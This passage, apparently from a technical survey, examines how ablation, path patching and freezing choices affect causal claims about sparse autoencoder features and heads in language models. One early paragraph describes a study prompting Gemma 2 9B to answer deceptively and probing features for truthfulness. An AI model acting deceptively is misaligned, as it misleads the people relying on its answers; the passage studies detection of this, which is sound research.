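Many published ablations remove the feature under study, but this can't reveal its causes. The earlier layers have already run and the encoder has already computed the feature's score when the feature is subtracted, so the subtraction can only change what happens downstream.

Liu and Deng say that removing a feature tests what it writes and is the wrong test for what it reads. They removed features that, judging by the SAE's weights, should promote a particular word. In Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, removing such a feature changed its word's score by a median of 0.8 to 7.1, depending on the layer. Removing another feature that fired at the same token with a contribution of the same length changed the score by 0.02 to 0.13. This is strong evidence about what the features do, but it doesn't show why they fired.

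The same applies to groups of features. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, told Gemma 2 9B to answer factual questions deceptively and looked for SAE features that influence whether it answers "True" or "False". Removing 16 features that mattered both to the answer and to a probe (a simple classifier that predicts truth from the activations) flipped 13% of the answers, while removing 16 that mattered mainly to the probe flipped 6%. A probe can apparently use features that the model makes little use of. Finding which heads or MLPs activated the 16 influential features would require intervening further upstream and measuring the change in those features rather than in the answers.

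### From feature to feature in GPT-2

To test whether one feature causes another, researchers ablate the earlier feature and measure the later one. Balcells, Lerner and colleagues (2024) did this in *Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs*, using GPT-2 Small and an SAE with 24,576 features on the residual stream at each of 12 layers. They had already measured, over 10 million tokens, how closely features in adjacent layers fire together, and wanted to know whether these correlations were causal. They sorted the feature pairs into ten bins by similarity and drew ten pairs per bin for each pair of layers. Then they removed the earlier feature, added the SAE's reconstruction error back, and recorded the average change in the later feature.

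Balcells and colleagues found that pairs of features that fired together more closely had larger effects on average, under all four similarity measures they tried. The relationship was loose, and they call the measures weak indicators of causal effect. They took the absolute value of each average change, so the results don't distinguish a feature that activates the later one from a feature that suppresses it. They also removed one feature at a time, so they would have missed a cause if another feature duplicated its effect.

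Many of the closest pairs are the same feature at different layers. For example, a feature for the word "panic" continues from layer 0 to layer 5, with correlations of 0.96 to 0.99 between neighboring layers. Ablating it at layer 4 would very likely weaken it at layer 5, so "panic" at layer 4 would be a true but useless answer to what caused "panic" at layer 5. A useful answer requires going back to where the feature first appears and finding which module wrote it.

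Other pairs look more like u and w. Balcells and colleagues found that a layer-2 feature for Estonia almost never fired unless two layer-1 features were active, one for places in the Baltic region and one for place names, Estonia in particular. These firing statistics would look the same whether the model combines the two layer-1 features or all three features simply respond to the same word. If the model combines them, removing either should switch off the Estonia feature.

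Instead of sampling pairs, one can ablate every feature in turn on a single text. For "Copyright (C" in GPT-2 Small, the strongest effects from layer to layer form separate chains, including one of features for text inside parentheses and others for words starting with C and for acronyms. Even the longest chain does not reach back to the embedding, presumably because an attention layer added the chain's first feature to the residual stream partway through the model. Ablating residual-stream features cannot confirm this, since it does not separate the contributions of different modules. The chains are not the whole mechanism, because removing all the features outside them ruins the model's predictions.

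### From an MLP's output to one of its features

In *Where Decoder Cosine Similarity Fails for SAE Feature Flow Discovery*, Droste, Adriano and colleagues (2026) used both a module intervention and a feature ablation on the same target features in Pythia-160M, a small research model. They trained separate SAEs on the residual stream before layer 8, the layer's MLP output, and the residual stream after the layer.

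The module intervention subtracted the whole MLP output, o, from the residual stream after the layer, r, and encoded the result again. The change in a target feature is its activation on r minus its activation on r − o. The feature ablation subtracted only one decoded MLP feature from o.

They used the module intervention to help choose candidates, each made up of a feature of the earlier stream, a feature of the MLP output and a target feature. At each token, they favored combinations in which the first two features were strongly active and the whole MLP had a large effect on the target. After further filtering, 262,735 candidates remained. Removing the MLP feature had a strong effect on the target in 38,125 of them (14.5%). So even when a whole MLP has a large effect on a target, removing one active feature of its output usually does not have a strong effect.

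The percentage depends on what counts as a strong effect. Droste and colleagues required a change of at least two standard deviations of the target's activation, so that features with large activations would not dominate. But if a feature is usually zero, its standard deviation over all tokens is small. If it fires at one token in a thousand, always with the same strength, two standard deviations are only about 6% of that strength. An effect that counts as strong may therefore leave the target nearly intact, and fewer candidates would have met a stricter criterion.

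In 88% of the strong cases, the target's decoder direction had a cosine similarity below 0.7 with both the earlier feature and the MLP feature. In Gemma 3 4B, where only the 30,000 highest-ranked candidates were tested, the figure was 53.6%. Comparing directions, as in the previous section, would have missed these causes, just as it would miss w.

Droste and colleagues describe each of these cases as a joint effect of the earlier feature and the MLP feature, but in this test they removed only the MLP feature. They tested the earlier feature's role in a smaller experiment by removing it, running the MLP again and measuring the MLP feature. Of the 4,096 highest-ranked pairs, 3,765 showed a strong change. This is good evidence that MLP features can depend heavily on particular features of the stream, though the highest-ranked pairs may not be typical. Droste and colleagues did not remove the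 earlier feature and measure the final target, which would have tested the whole chain.

### Causes inside the reconstruction error

Suppose again that w is missing from the SAE between A and M. Ablating u while keeping the error in place still removes 100% of z. Someone who ablated each feature in the dictionary would find that u accounts for all of z and stop, without learning that z also depends on w. They would discover this only by removing the error itself, which lowers z by 80%.

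Deleting the residual-stream SAEs' errors damaged the model, which showed that real models depend on what the SAEs miss. Marks and colleagues also deleted the errors of the attention and MLP SAEs, and this did less harm, probably because a residual-stream error can contain anything that earlier layers wrote, while an MLP's error contains only part of what that MLP wrote.

Removing only a few of the features in their verb-agreement graphs was enough to destroy the models' performance on the task, even with all the errors left in place. The features and the errors can both be necessary, as with u and w.

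Later experiments on Gemma 2 2B studied the errors further using sentence openings like "The girls that the assistants hate", after which the model has to choose a singular or plural verb. Replacing nearly all residual-stream errors at the last token with their averages reduced performance to 0.13, on a scale where 1 is the normal model and 0 is a model with everything replaced by averages. The experimenters then restored some features to their original values while keeping the errors at their averages. Restoring only the most important feature at layer 18, which detects a plural subject, did not improve performance. Restoring the top 25 features at that layer raised performance to about 0.6, and doing the same at both layers 18 and 19 raised it above 0.75.

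Restoring a feature to its original value can only help if the ablation had changed it, so at least some of these features depended on earlier errors. A search that ablated only features would have missed this part of their cause. The errors might contain features that the SAEs failed to learn, or intermediate steps of a computation that the model spreads over several layers, but the experiments don't show which.

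Balcells and colleagues checked whether features that are active in one layer but have no counterpart in the next are hidden in the next layer's error. They projected that error onto the missing feature's decoder direction and found no sign of the feature. They suggest that such features split up or merge with others. However, the test could only detect a feature that kept its direction, so it doesn't rule out that the error holds the same information in another form.

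### From a drop in the feature to a claim about its cause

Studies of this kind usually reason as follows: intervening on component C lowers the target feature, so C is responsible for it. C can be a head, a module or an upstream feature. The inference needs five premises:

1. The intervention removed only C's contribution.
2. The change reached the target by the route that the researcher claims.
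3. No other component compensated for C or duplicated it.
4. The value put in C's place represents C's absence.
5. The researcher measured the change in the target correctly.

The table for the small model shows why the route needs its own premise. Removing w lowers z by 80%, so a claim that w feeds z directly would pass the test and still be false. If the third premise fails, a real cause usually appears to have little or no effect. The fourth premise is in doubt for w because w is 3 on every text in the dataset, so replacing it with its average would change nothing. The fifth can fail when, for instance, the researcher records only whether the feature is on or off.

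The choice between features and modules affects the first premise most, because whether an operation removes "only C" depends on what C is. If C is a whole MLP, zero-ablating it removes the right thing, including the constant and the error. If C is one feature that the MLP writes, zero-ablating the MLP removes far too much, and the 14.5% that Droste and colleagues found suggests how often the conclusion would be wrong. If C is the MLP's contribution to a residual-stream feature, ablating that feature in the stream also removes what other modules wrote along it. In all three cases, splicing in a reconstruction without its error removes more than C.

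Subtracting exactly fᵢdᵢ seems safe by comparison. But it removes one term from the SAE's description of the activation, and that term need not correspond to anything separate in the model. Delisle and Tan found a case where it does not. In many language models, a few coordinates of the residual stream take on enormous values at some tokens. These "massive activations" put most of the variance along a single direction, between 70% and 99.9% of it in the middle layers of the ten models they studied. An SAE has to reproduce this direction, and it can do so with one feature or with several that each point partly elsewhere. In two dimensions, for example:

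5 × (1, 1) + 5 × (1, −1) = (10, 0)

The activation on the right is zero in its second coordinate. Ablating the first feature by subtraction leaves (5, −5), so a target feature that reads the second coordinate will change, even though the model never stored anything there.

Delisle and Tan tested for this on the 50 features whose removal did the most damage to a model's predictions. They kept the part of each feature along the dominant direction and subtracted the rest. In the four models they tested this way, this caused 88% to 100% of the damage from removing the whole feature. In GPT-2, 47 of the top 50 features had no match in a second SAE trained from a different random start, compared with about 27 of 50 features chosen at random. Broken cancellation explains both findings. If the subtracted part instead carried real information, one would expect the second SAE to find features this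 important to the model too.

The problem affects only about 1% of features in use, and the two Gemma 2 models in the study hardly showed it. But those features are concentrated at the top of rankings by ablation effect, where researchers look for causes. Delisle and Tan ranked features by damage to the model's predictions, not by their effect on a target feature, but the leftover vector can reach a target feature's encoder just as well. They largely prevented the problem by removing the dominant direction from the activations before training the SAE and adding it back afterwards. This raised the share of top features that a second SAE also found to between 73% and 99.5% in the affected models.

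Training a second SAE is a useful check on an ablation. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* describes a procedure that matches each feature to one in a second SAE trained on the same layer, ablates the match, and compares the outcomes. The second SAE may have split one feature into several, so the procedure also allows a match to combine up to eight features. If the target falls under one ablation but not the other, the effect probably comes from the SAE's dictionary rather than from the model.

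Ablating other features for comparison takes less computation, but the choice of features matters. Tiwari and colleagues compared removing their influential features with removing random ones, which flipped only 1% of answers. Most features in an SAE are inactive on any given text, so removing random ones usually subtracts nothing, and removing almost any active feature would have a larger effect. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* uses a stricter test, with control features about as active as the ones under study. Removing nine selected features lowered accuracy on one task from 100% to 18.4%, while removing nine similarly active ones left it at 93.6% on average. To test an upstream cause in the same way, one can subtract another active feature whose contribution has the same length, as Liu and Deng did, and see whether the target feature's activation falls as much.

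## Which later computations are frozen and which are run again

Removing head A from the small model lowers the target z by 100% if the MLP M runs again afterwards. If M is instead frozen at its output from the unmodified run, z falls by only 20%. Removing M lowers z by 80% either way. So A looks like a more important cause than M only when M runs again.

Both answers are correct. Freezing M measures how much of z comes directly from A's output, while recomputing M measures how much of z depends on A through any path. An ablation supports a claim about how a component affects a feature only if the choice of what to freeze matches the claim.

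### Direct, total and path-specific effects

Causal mediation analysis is a branch of statistics that separates the routes by which a cause affects an outcome. *Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2013) defines the main quantities by comparing the outcome under two values of the cause. Here the cause is A's output, and its two values are intact and removed.

| Effect of removing A | M computes from | M writes | z reads from A | z | Change |
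|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing removed | A intact | 4 | u = 2 | 5 | |
| Total | A removed | 0 | u = 0 | 0 | −5 |
| Direct | A intact (M frozen) | 4 | u = 0 | 4 | −1 |
| Indirect | A removed | 0 | u = 2 | 1 | −4 |

Freezing can't produce the last row because removing A also removes the u that z reads directly, no matter what else is held constant. Isolating the indirect effect requires giving M and z different versions of A's output.

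The direct and indirect effects add up to the total here, despite M's threshold, because z adds what it gets from A and M. Pearl shows that direct and indirect effects always add up this way in linear models, but not in general. Suppose z had a JumpReLU threshold of 4.5. Removing A from the direct route would leave a score of 4, and removing it from M's input would leave 1. Either change would switch z off, so the direct, indirect and total effects would all be −5, and the total couldn't be meaningfully split into direct and indirect shares.

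The value we freeze M at can also change the result. Pearl describes a drug that works only when taken with aspirin, and a patient who takes aspirin only when treated with the drug. If we hold aspirin at zero, its level without treatment, the drug has no direct effect, but if we hold it at a normal dose, the drug works. Similarly, in the small model with the threshold of 4.5, removing A switches z off if we hold M at 4, but changes nothing if we hold M at 0, because z is already off.

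A total effect can also be small because effects along two paths cancel. Pearl's example is a contraceptive pill suspected of causing blood clots. The pill also prevents pregnancies, which make clots more likely, so its total effect on clots could be close to zero even if it directly causes them. Similarly, a head could raise a target feature's activation directly and lower it through a later MLP.

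With more than one later component, there are more than two routes. A path-specific effect is the effect along any chosen set of them. In Pearl's method, each variable receives the changed value of an input if the link from that input is on a chosen route, and the original value if it isn't. For w, the direct effect is zero and the whole 80% fall passes through M, which ordinary ablation could not show.

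### Path patching

Path patching applies this recipe to a neural network. *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) introduced it to study how GPT-2 Small predicts the next name in a prompt like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the answer is "Mary". The procedure first runs the model on the original prompt and on an altered one. It then starts from the original activations and replaces the output of one head, the sender, with that head's output from the altered prompt. This changes the query, key or value input of a later head, the receiver, and a final run measures how much the answer changes.

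The procedure freezes the heads between sender and receiver but recomputes the MLPs between them, so a "direct" effect includes everything that passes through those MLPs. By this definition, A's direct effect on z would be 100% rather than 20%. It helps to check which components were recomputed before comparing direct effects from different papers.

*MURANO* (2026) retested one of the claimed routes. Three "name mover" heads attend from the end of the sentence to "Mary", and some earlier heads supposedly adjust the name movers' queries so that they don't attend to "John". Altering only this route to two of the name movers reduced the model's preference for "Mary" by 28.9% and 22.8% of the gap between the original and altered prompts. For the third, the preference rose by 4.9%, so the claim about the route holds for only two of the three heads.

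Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, extended the method to any set of routes. They rewrite the computation so that every route gets its own copy of the input. For the small model, this gives

z = ReLU(0.5u₁ + 2·ReLU(u₂ + w₂ − 3))

In a normal run, u₁ and u₂ are equal, but an experimenter can now change one without the other. To test whether certain routes matter, the experimenter feeds a different input to all the other routes and checks whether the output stays the same.

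Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tried this on the induction heads of a two-layer model without MLPs. In the usual account, an earlier head marks each token with the one before it, and the induction head uses the mark to find the token it should copy. They first kept only the routes this account describes. These explained 28.2% of the heads' effect on the model's prediction error, where 100% would mean that the error never changed on any example. They then added routes through other first-layer heads, routes from a few more preceding tokens, and routes by which one head copies words that tend to be repeated. This raised the figure to 73.5%. The heads in the usual account do play the roles it describes, but it leaves out most of the routes they use.

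A high score would show that the chosen routes are sufficient, not that they are the only ones. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues compare this to a majority vote among identical voters, where any majority is enough to reproduce the result. To apply the method to an SAE feature, one would record the feature's pre-activation instead of the prediction error.

### Freezing MLP outputs

Freezing every MLP after the suspected cause leaves only the routes through the residual stream and the attention heads. This hides every effect that depends on a later MLP computing something new, which in w's case is the entire effect. It also puts the model into a state it would never reach by itself, because M still writes 4 although its input no longer contains anything from which it could compute 4. The 20% fall is therefore a poor prediction of what would happen if A were really missing.

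Some experiments need to freeze certain MLPs and recompute others. For example, each cross-layer transcoder feature in *Circuit Tracing* writes to the MLP outputs of several layers. Changing each of these outputs along the feature's decoder vector while the model runs can count the feature's effect twice. A residual-stream SAE feature doesn't have this problem because it has only one location, so one can subtract it there and recompute everything after it.

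Suppose a feature accounts for 2 units of the MLP output at layer 2 and 2 units at layer 3, and that in the original model the layer-3 MLP computes its 2 units from the 2 units at layer 2. If we subtract the feature at layer 2, the layer-3 MLP then outputs 0. Subtracting the feature's 2 units there as well brings that output to −2. The stream has now lost 6 units, although the feature accounted for only 4. This error could become large over many layers.

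*Circuit Tracing* avoids it with a method called constrained patching:

1. Run the model without changes and store its MLP outputs and attention patterns.
2. Choose a range of layers. For each layer in the range, calculate what the MLP output would be with the feature scaled by r, which is o + (r − 1)fd, where o is the stored output, f the feature's activation and d its decoder vector for that layer.
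3. Clamp the MLP outputs in the range to these values, so that they don't respond to one another's changes.
4. Run the layers after the range again, keeping the attention patterns frozen.

When r = 0 and the range covers layers 2 and 3, both MLP outputs in the example become 0, and the stream loses exactly 4 units.

However, clamping overwrites indirect effects inside the range. Suppose the range runs from layer 1 to layer 5, and altering a layer-1 feature weakens a feature at layer 3. The weaker layer-3 feature would normally change the MLP outputs at layers 4 and 5, but those outputs are already fixed. A longer range removes more of what the feature writes but leaves fewer layers whose MLP outputs can change. If the range covered every layer, the experiment could not measure how the MLPs respond.

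The choice of range can therefore change the result. The model completes the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". The features for "Analytics" act mostly through features at layer 13 and beyond that promote parts of the acronym. *Circuit Tracing* predicts from the graph that suppressing the "Analytics" features will have less effect once the range extends past those layers. For each group of features in this case study, the paper reports the range that suppressed the output most, so its figures are better read as the largest effects found than as typical ones.

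To include the knock-on effects, one can use iterative patching:

1. Alter the feature at its own layer and add the changed MLP output to the stream.
2. At the next layer, encode the changed stream with the transcoder to get new feature activations.
3. Decode these activations into a new MLP output, add it to the stream, and repeat until the end of the range.
4. Put the resulting stream back into the original model and run the remaining layers.

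Features inside the range can now weaken, strengthen or switch on in response to the change. But the transcoder computes these responses, and it only approximates the MLPs. Each layer's errors enter the stream that the next layer encodes, so they accumulate. If each step passed on only 90% of a change, about 53% would be left after six steps. The altered activations may also be unlike those the transcoder was trained on.

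*Circuit Tracing* prefers constrained patching for checking a graph's edges, because limiting indirect effects is useful for that check. An edge that ends where the range ends passes easily, since the frozen computation nearly guarantees the result. Neither method is ideal for measuring a cross-layer feature's total effect on a distant target, because constrained patching leaves out part of the effect and iterative patching may distort it.

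### Edges that include the effects of MLPs

In the attribution graphs described so far, an edge leaves out effects that pass through other features. Those effects appear as longer paths. *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (Hu, Ward and colleagues, 2026) builds graphs whose edges have a different meaning.

Their aim was to find out what further training had changed in a model. They compared Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the base model, with a version of it trained to reason at length before answering. At each layer, they trained a small transcoder, the adapter, to supply the difference between the two models' MLPs:

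reasoning model's MLP output ≈ base model's MLP output + adapter output

The base MLP is frozen in the sense that its weights don't change during training, but it still computes a new output whenever its input changes.

The only nodes in the graph are the adapter's features, the token embeddings and the possible next tokens. An edge between two nodes includes both the direct effect through the residual stream and any effect through the base model's MLPs. If M were a base MLP in such a graph, w could have an edge to z, although it had none when a transcoder feature replaced M.

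In one example, the model has just worked out the correct answer, 70, to a competition problem, and its most likely next word is "Wait". Most of the influence on this word comes from adapter features that promote words of hesitation. Apart from features active on the prompt's formatting tokens, the influence on these hesitation features comes mostly from token embeddings. Hu and colleagues found no meaningful influence from the "70" and no adapter features that check the answer. They conclude that the hesitation features rely mainly on what the base model already represents. That seems reasonable, but an edge from an embedding shows only where the influence began. The base model may have taken many steps to turn those tokens into something the hesitation features respond to, and the graph omits these steps.

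They tested the two groups of features by letting the modified model write whole responses, with everything recomputed. Removing the hesitation features lowered the frequency of "wait" from 5.5 to 1.5 per thousand tokens, and removing the formatting features as well lowered it to 0.5. They also added features to a model with the base model's MLPs and the reasoning model's other weights, which hardly ever hesitates. The frequency was 0.2 with the formatting features alone, 1.5 with the hesitation features alone, and 8.2 with both. The groups clearly depend on each other, much as u and w do. However, the experiment counted words rather than measuring the hesitation features' activations, so it supports the edge between the groups only indirectly.

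### Freezing normalization scales

Normalization divides the stream by its size r, and freezing r hides any effect that a component has by changing that size. To see this in the small model, suppose the stream consists of the three coordinates u, w and m, and RMSNorm is applied before z's encoder reads it:

r = √((2² + 3² + 4²)/3) = 3.11

z = (0.5 × 2 + 4)/3.11 = 1.61

If we remove w and keep both M's output and r frozen, z doesn't change. If we keep M's output frozen but recompute r, r falls to 2.58 and z rises 20% to 1.94. So w was lowering z only by making the vector longer.

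Real models may use this effect. In many of them, the residual stream grows from layer to layer, and *Circuit Tracing* cites Heimersheim and Turner's conjecture that this happens because layers get rid of old information by writing much larger new vectors instead of canceling the old ones. The new vectors increase r, which shrinks everything already in the stream. With r frozen, a component that suppressed a target feature in this way would seem to have no effect on it. *Circuit Tracing* also suggests that frozen scales may be one reason its replacement model predicts the direction of changes in later layers much more accurately than their size.

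Gemma 2, the model family in several of the experiments described earlier, has a further complication, because it also normalizes each module's output before adding it to the stream. *Order-Level Attention Similarity Across Language Models* (2025) works out the result for attention. Leaving out the learned constants, the layer writes

(o₁ + o₂ + o₃ + …) / RMS(o₁ + o₂ + o₃ + …)

where o₁, o₂ and so on are the outputs of the heads and RMS is the root-mean-square size. Removing one head changes the divisor for all the others. Suppose there are two heads, which output (3, 0) and (0, 4). Their sum has an RMS of 3.54, so the stream receives (0.85, 1.13). Without the second head, the RMS is 2.12 and the stream receives (1.41, 0). The first head's contribution has grown by two thirds, although the head itself did nothing different. Halving the outputs of both heads, on the other hand, would have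 no effect at all.

Zero-ablating a head in Gemma 2 therefore measures the combined effect of losing that head and boosting the rest of its layer. If the remaining heads also write to the target feature, the boost could hide part of the loss. Freezing the divisor gives (0.85, 0) instead, which isolates the head's own contribution. Recomputing the divisor is still the better way to see how the model behaves without the head.

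### Freezing attention patterns

An attention head's output is a weighted sum of vectors from earlier tokens. Freezing the attention pattern fixes the weights but lets the vectors change. An upstream feature can then affect the target feature by changing those vectors, but not by changing how much the head attends to each token.

Suppose an attention head takes a value of 4 from one token and 0 from another. A feature on the first token triples that token's attention weight relative to the second but doesn't change its value, so the weights are 0.75 and 0.25 and the head outputs 3. If we remove the feature with the weights frozen, the output remains 3 and the feature seems irrelevant. If we recompute the weights, they become 0.5 each and the output falls to 2.

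Attribution graphs freeze attention patterns so that features affect one another linearly. Some studies also freeze them during interventions. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) does so to isolate the route through the MLPs, and *Circuit Tracing* does so when it tests its graphs. Tests with frozen patterns can't detect a cause that acts by redirecting attention, because they block the same route that the graph leaves out.

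This is a serious omission when the choice of where to attend is the interesting part. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The graph shows that features on the earlier "Sally" led to this answer, but not why the model attended to that word. Given a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended, the model answers "B". The graph traces this answer to the letter B in the list of options, but doesn't explain how the model identified B as correct.

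### Tracing why a head attends where it does

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, addressed this gap. Before a head turns its scores into weights, the score between the attending token q and an earlier token k is

score = x_q · (W_QK x_k)

where W_QK is a fixed matrix that combines the head's query and key weights. They replace both x_q and x_k with sums of SAE features and multiply out:

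score = Σᵢ Σⱼ fᵢgⱼ (dᵢ · W_QK dⱼ) + terms with constants and errors

Here fᵢ is the activation of feature i at the attending token, gⱼ is the activation of feature j at the earlier token, and dᵢ and dⱼ are their decoder directions. Each term depends on a pair of features and becomes zero if either is removed, so dividing it between them requires choosing a convention. Sorting the terms by size shows which pairs contribute most to the head's attention to a token.

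The terms add up to a token's attention score but don't fully explain its attention weight. The weights must add up to 1, so a token's weight can also rise because other tokens' scores fall. Kamath and colleagues can calculate the terms for those tokens too, but they still have to look by hand for the tokens that matter.

Kamath and colleagues also need to know which heads carried an edge, since there is little point in explaining the attention of a head that played no part. This is hard when two features are several layers apart, because information can pass through a chain of heads. If each layer has 12 heads, and information can pass through one of them or skip the layer, three layers allow 13³ = 2,197 routes, before counting the choice of tokens. They therefore use a residual-stream SAE at every layer, so that each edge crosses only one layer.

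Without transcoders, the effects through MLPs are no longer linear, so the edges may hold only for the prompt being studied. The formula also uses the target feature's decoder direction instead of its encoder vector, so its estimate of how much a head contributed to activating the feature may be wrong.

Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, kept the transcoders and calculated each edge twice, once as usual and once with a chosen head blocked. The difference is what passed through that head. A route through two heads counts toward both, so these amounts can add up to more than the edge. They also retrained GPT-2 to use only 0.22% of its attention connections, with almost no loss in prediction accuracy. Explaining 90% of an edge then took 3.4 times fewer heads on average. For the prompt "The opposite of 'large' is", five heads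 carried 80% of the influence from the "large" features to the answer "small", compared with more than forty in the ordinary model. The simpler explanation applies to the retrained model, and the original may work differently.

A case Kamath and colleagues studied shows how much freezing attention patterns can hide. They asked Claude 3.5 Haiku whether the color of a banana is yellow, and it answered "Yes". When they changed "yellow" to "red", it answered "No". In the first case, features on "banana" fed a feature for plausible properties, and in the second they fed a feature for statements that don't fit together. The features on "banana" differed too little to explain this, but different heads carried the information. One set of heads attends to "banana" when the color matches, and another when it doesn't. Weakening a "yellow" feature and adding a "red" one only where these heads compute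 their queries was enough to change the answer to "No". This intervention would have had no effect if the attention patterns had been frozen.

In the "Aunt Sally" example, the important heads responded to features on "Sally" that mark it as the name of an aunt or uncle. Kamath and colleagues removed these features from the heads' key inputs only, leaving the information that the heads carry unchanged, and the model began to suggest common names for aunts instead. This required intervening on roughly 3–10% of the model's heads, or fewer than half as many when they froze the attention patterns of all the other heads. They suspect that when the patterns are free to change, later heads start attending to "Sally" once the earlier ones stop.

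## When other components compensate for or duplicate the one removed

If Kamath and colleagues are right that later heads take over in the "Aunt Sally" example, then the effect of removing the earlier heads understates their contribution in the unmodified run. Researchers call it self-repair when later components change their output after a removal and offset part of the loss. Redundancy can also hide a cause, even if no other component changes its output. If two components each supply enough to activate the target, the target still activates when either one is removed.

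### A backup head in the small model

Suppose the small model also has a head B that runs after A. When A's output is missing, B writes 3 units, which z's encoder reads with weight 1. Otherwise, B writes nothing. M doesn't read B, so the target is now z = ReLU(0.5u + m + b), where b is B's output.

| Intervention | m | b | z | Fall in z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 0 | 5 | |
| Remove A, recompute B | 0 | 3 | 3 | 40% |
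| Remove A, freeze B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| Remove M | 0 | 0 | 1 | 80% |
| Remove B | 4 | 0 | 5 | 0% |
| Remove A and B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100% |

Removing A lowered z by 100% before B existed, but now lowers it by only 40%. This makes M look twice as important as A, even though M computes its output entirely from what A writes. The 40% correctly predicts how much z would fall if the model lost A, but it is a poor measure of how much z depended on A in the original run, when B wrote nothing.

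### Measuring self-repair in output scores

The studies that established self-repair in language models measured logits, the scores a model gives to possible next tokens. A component has a direct effect on a logit just as it has a direct contribution to a feature.

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, studied a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model on 1,209 factual prompts, such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of". They replaced one layer's output with its output on other prompts, ran the rest of the model again, and compared every later layer's direct effect on the top token before and after:

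compensatory effect = Σ over later layers (direct effect after the ablation − direct effect before it)

*The Hydra Effect*, named after the monster that grows new heads, gives an example in which ablating attention layer 18 caused attention layer 20 to increase its own direct effect. Some late MLPs also compensated. They normally lower the top token's score, but lowered it less once an attention layer that promoted the token was removed. In the middle layers, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit. Compensation tracked the lost direct effect most closely at layer 23 of 32, where a linear fit explained 92% of the variance and almost all of the response came from the MLPs. The model repaired itself in this way even though it was trained without dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training and had been suggested as the source of self-repair.

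Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, removed single heads instead of whole layers, and used ordinary pretraining text. Their measure is

self-repair = change in the logit − change in the removed head's direct effect

If a head contributes 0.5 to the correct token's logit and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. Many heads in the later layers of several model families showed self-repair, but it was incomplete on average and varied enormously between tokens. On some tokens, the correct token's logit rose after the removal. Rushing and Nanda argue that searches can still find the important components, because a few matter so much more than the rest that they stand out even when their effects are greatly underestimated. Components of borderline importance are more likely to be missed.

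Part of the repair involves no later head or MLP at all. Removing a head usually makes the residual stream shorter, so the final normalization divides everything that remains by a smaller number. If S is the divisor before the removal and S′ the divisor after it, then

change in the logit = (S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in the head's direct effect

If a logit is 10, a head's direct effect is 0.5, and the ratio S/S′ is 1.02, ablating the head changes the logit by 0.2 − 0.51 = −0.31. The 2% change in scale therefore offsets more than a third of the 0.5 loss. Rushing and Nanda give a rough estimate that normalization offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect on average. They recommend freezing the divisor during ablations as one remedy.

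### The same quantity for a feature

For an SAE feature, the pre-activation p takes the place of the logit. If e is the target's encoder vector, o is the removed component's output, and a prime marks a value after the removal, the formula becomes

self-repair of p = (p′ − p) − (e · o′ − e · o)

For A in the small model, this gives (3 − 5) − (0 − 1) = −1. It is negative even though B restored 3 units, because M lost 4 at the same time. The formula adds up every later response, helpful or harmful. Rushing and Nanda call the harmful kind downstream breakage and leave it out. Leaving it out is easier to justify for heads near the end of a model, where there is little left to break, than for a target feature whose causes are many layers earlier.

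Freezing the suspected backup separates the two:

compensation by B = p(A removed, B recomputed) − p(A removed, B frozen) = 3 − 0 = 3

Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, applied this subtraction to a difference in logits, using the GPT-2 Small heads that complete "John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Removing the three name movers lowered Mary's logit lead over John only from 2.57 to 2.29, while eight backup heads raised their combined direct contribution from 0.57 to 1.68. When Gong and colleagues froze these eight heads at their original outputs, the lead fell by a further 0.57. That is about half of the 1.11 rise in the backups' contribution, so other components probably responded too.

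McGrath and colleagues left open whether features show a Hydra effect, and a limited search found no study that measures either quantity for an SAE feature. The figures for logits may not apply to features. If an SAE reads the residual stream directly, nothing normalizes the stream before it reaches the encoder, so the model's final normalization can't restore the SAE's features. But the divisors in the layers between the removed component and the feature can still change, as can the scaling in SAEs like those of Gao and colleagues.

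The next layer may partly compensate for a removed layer. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, compared what neighboring layers write to the residual stream. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3 and Gemma, the two outputs pointed in partly opposite directions, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2. If both vectors are equally long, the second cancels a fifth of the first. When the researchers changed the strength of the first layer's output, the second layer's correction changed too. Removing a layer should therefore also remove some of the next layer's correction, so the stream should lose less than the layer wrote. The effect on a particular feature depends on the feature's direction, because layers correct some directions and reinforce others. GPT-2, the model in which researchers first found backup heads, doesn't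 show this pattern.

### Whether a backup switches on or was working all along

Head B switches on when A is removed. Another head could produce the same result without a switch by always writing 3 − 1.5u, where u is A's output. This head writes nothing when u = 2 and writes 3 when A is removed. Completely ablating A doesn't distinguish the two heads, but halving A's output does, because B still writes nothing while the other head writes 1.5.

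Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, ran this kind of test on four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters that judged statements true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried slightly more than half of the verdict. The team moved these neurons in steps from their value on a statement towards their value on its false or true counterpart, and measured the contribution E of each of 81 later units (neurons and similar directions in the weights). They describe it with a straight line:

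E(λ) = own + γλ

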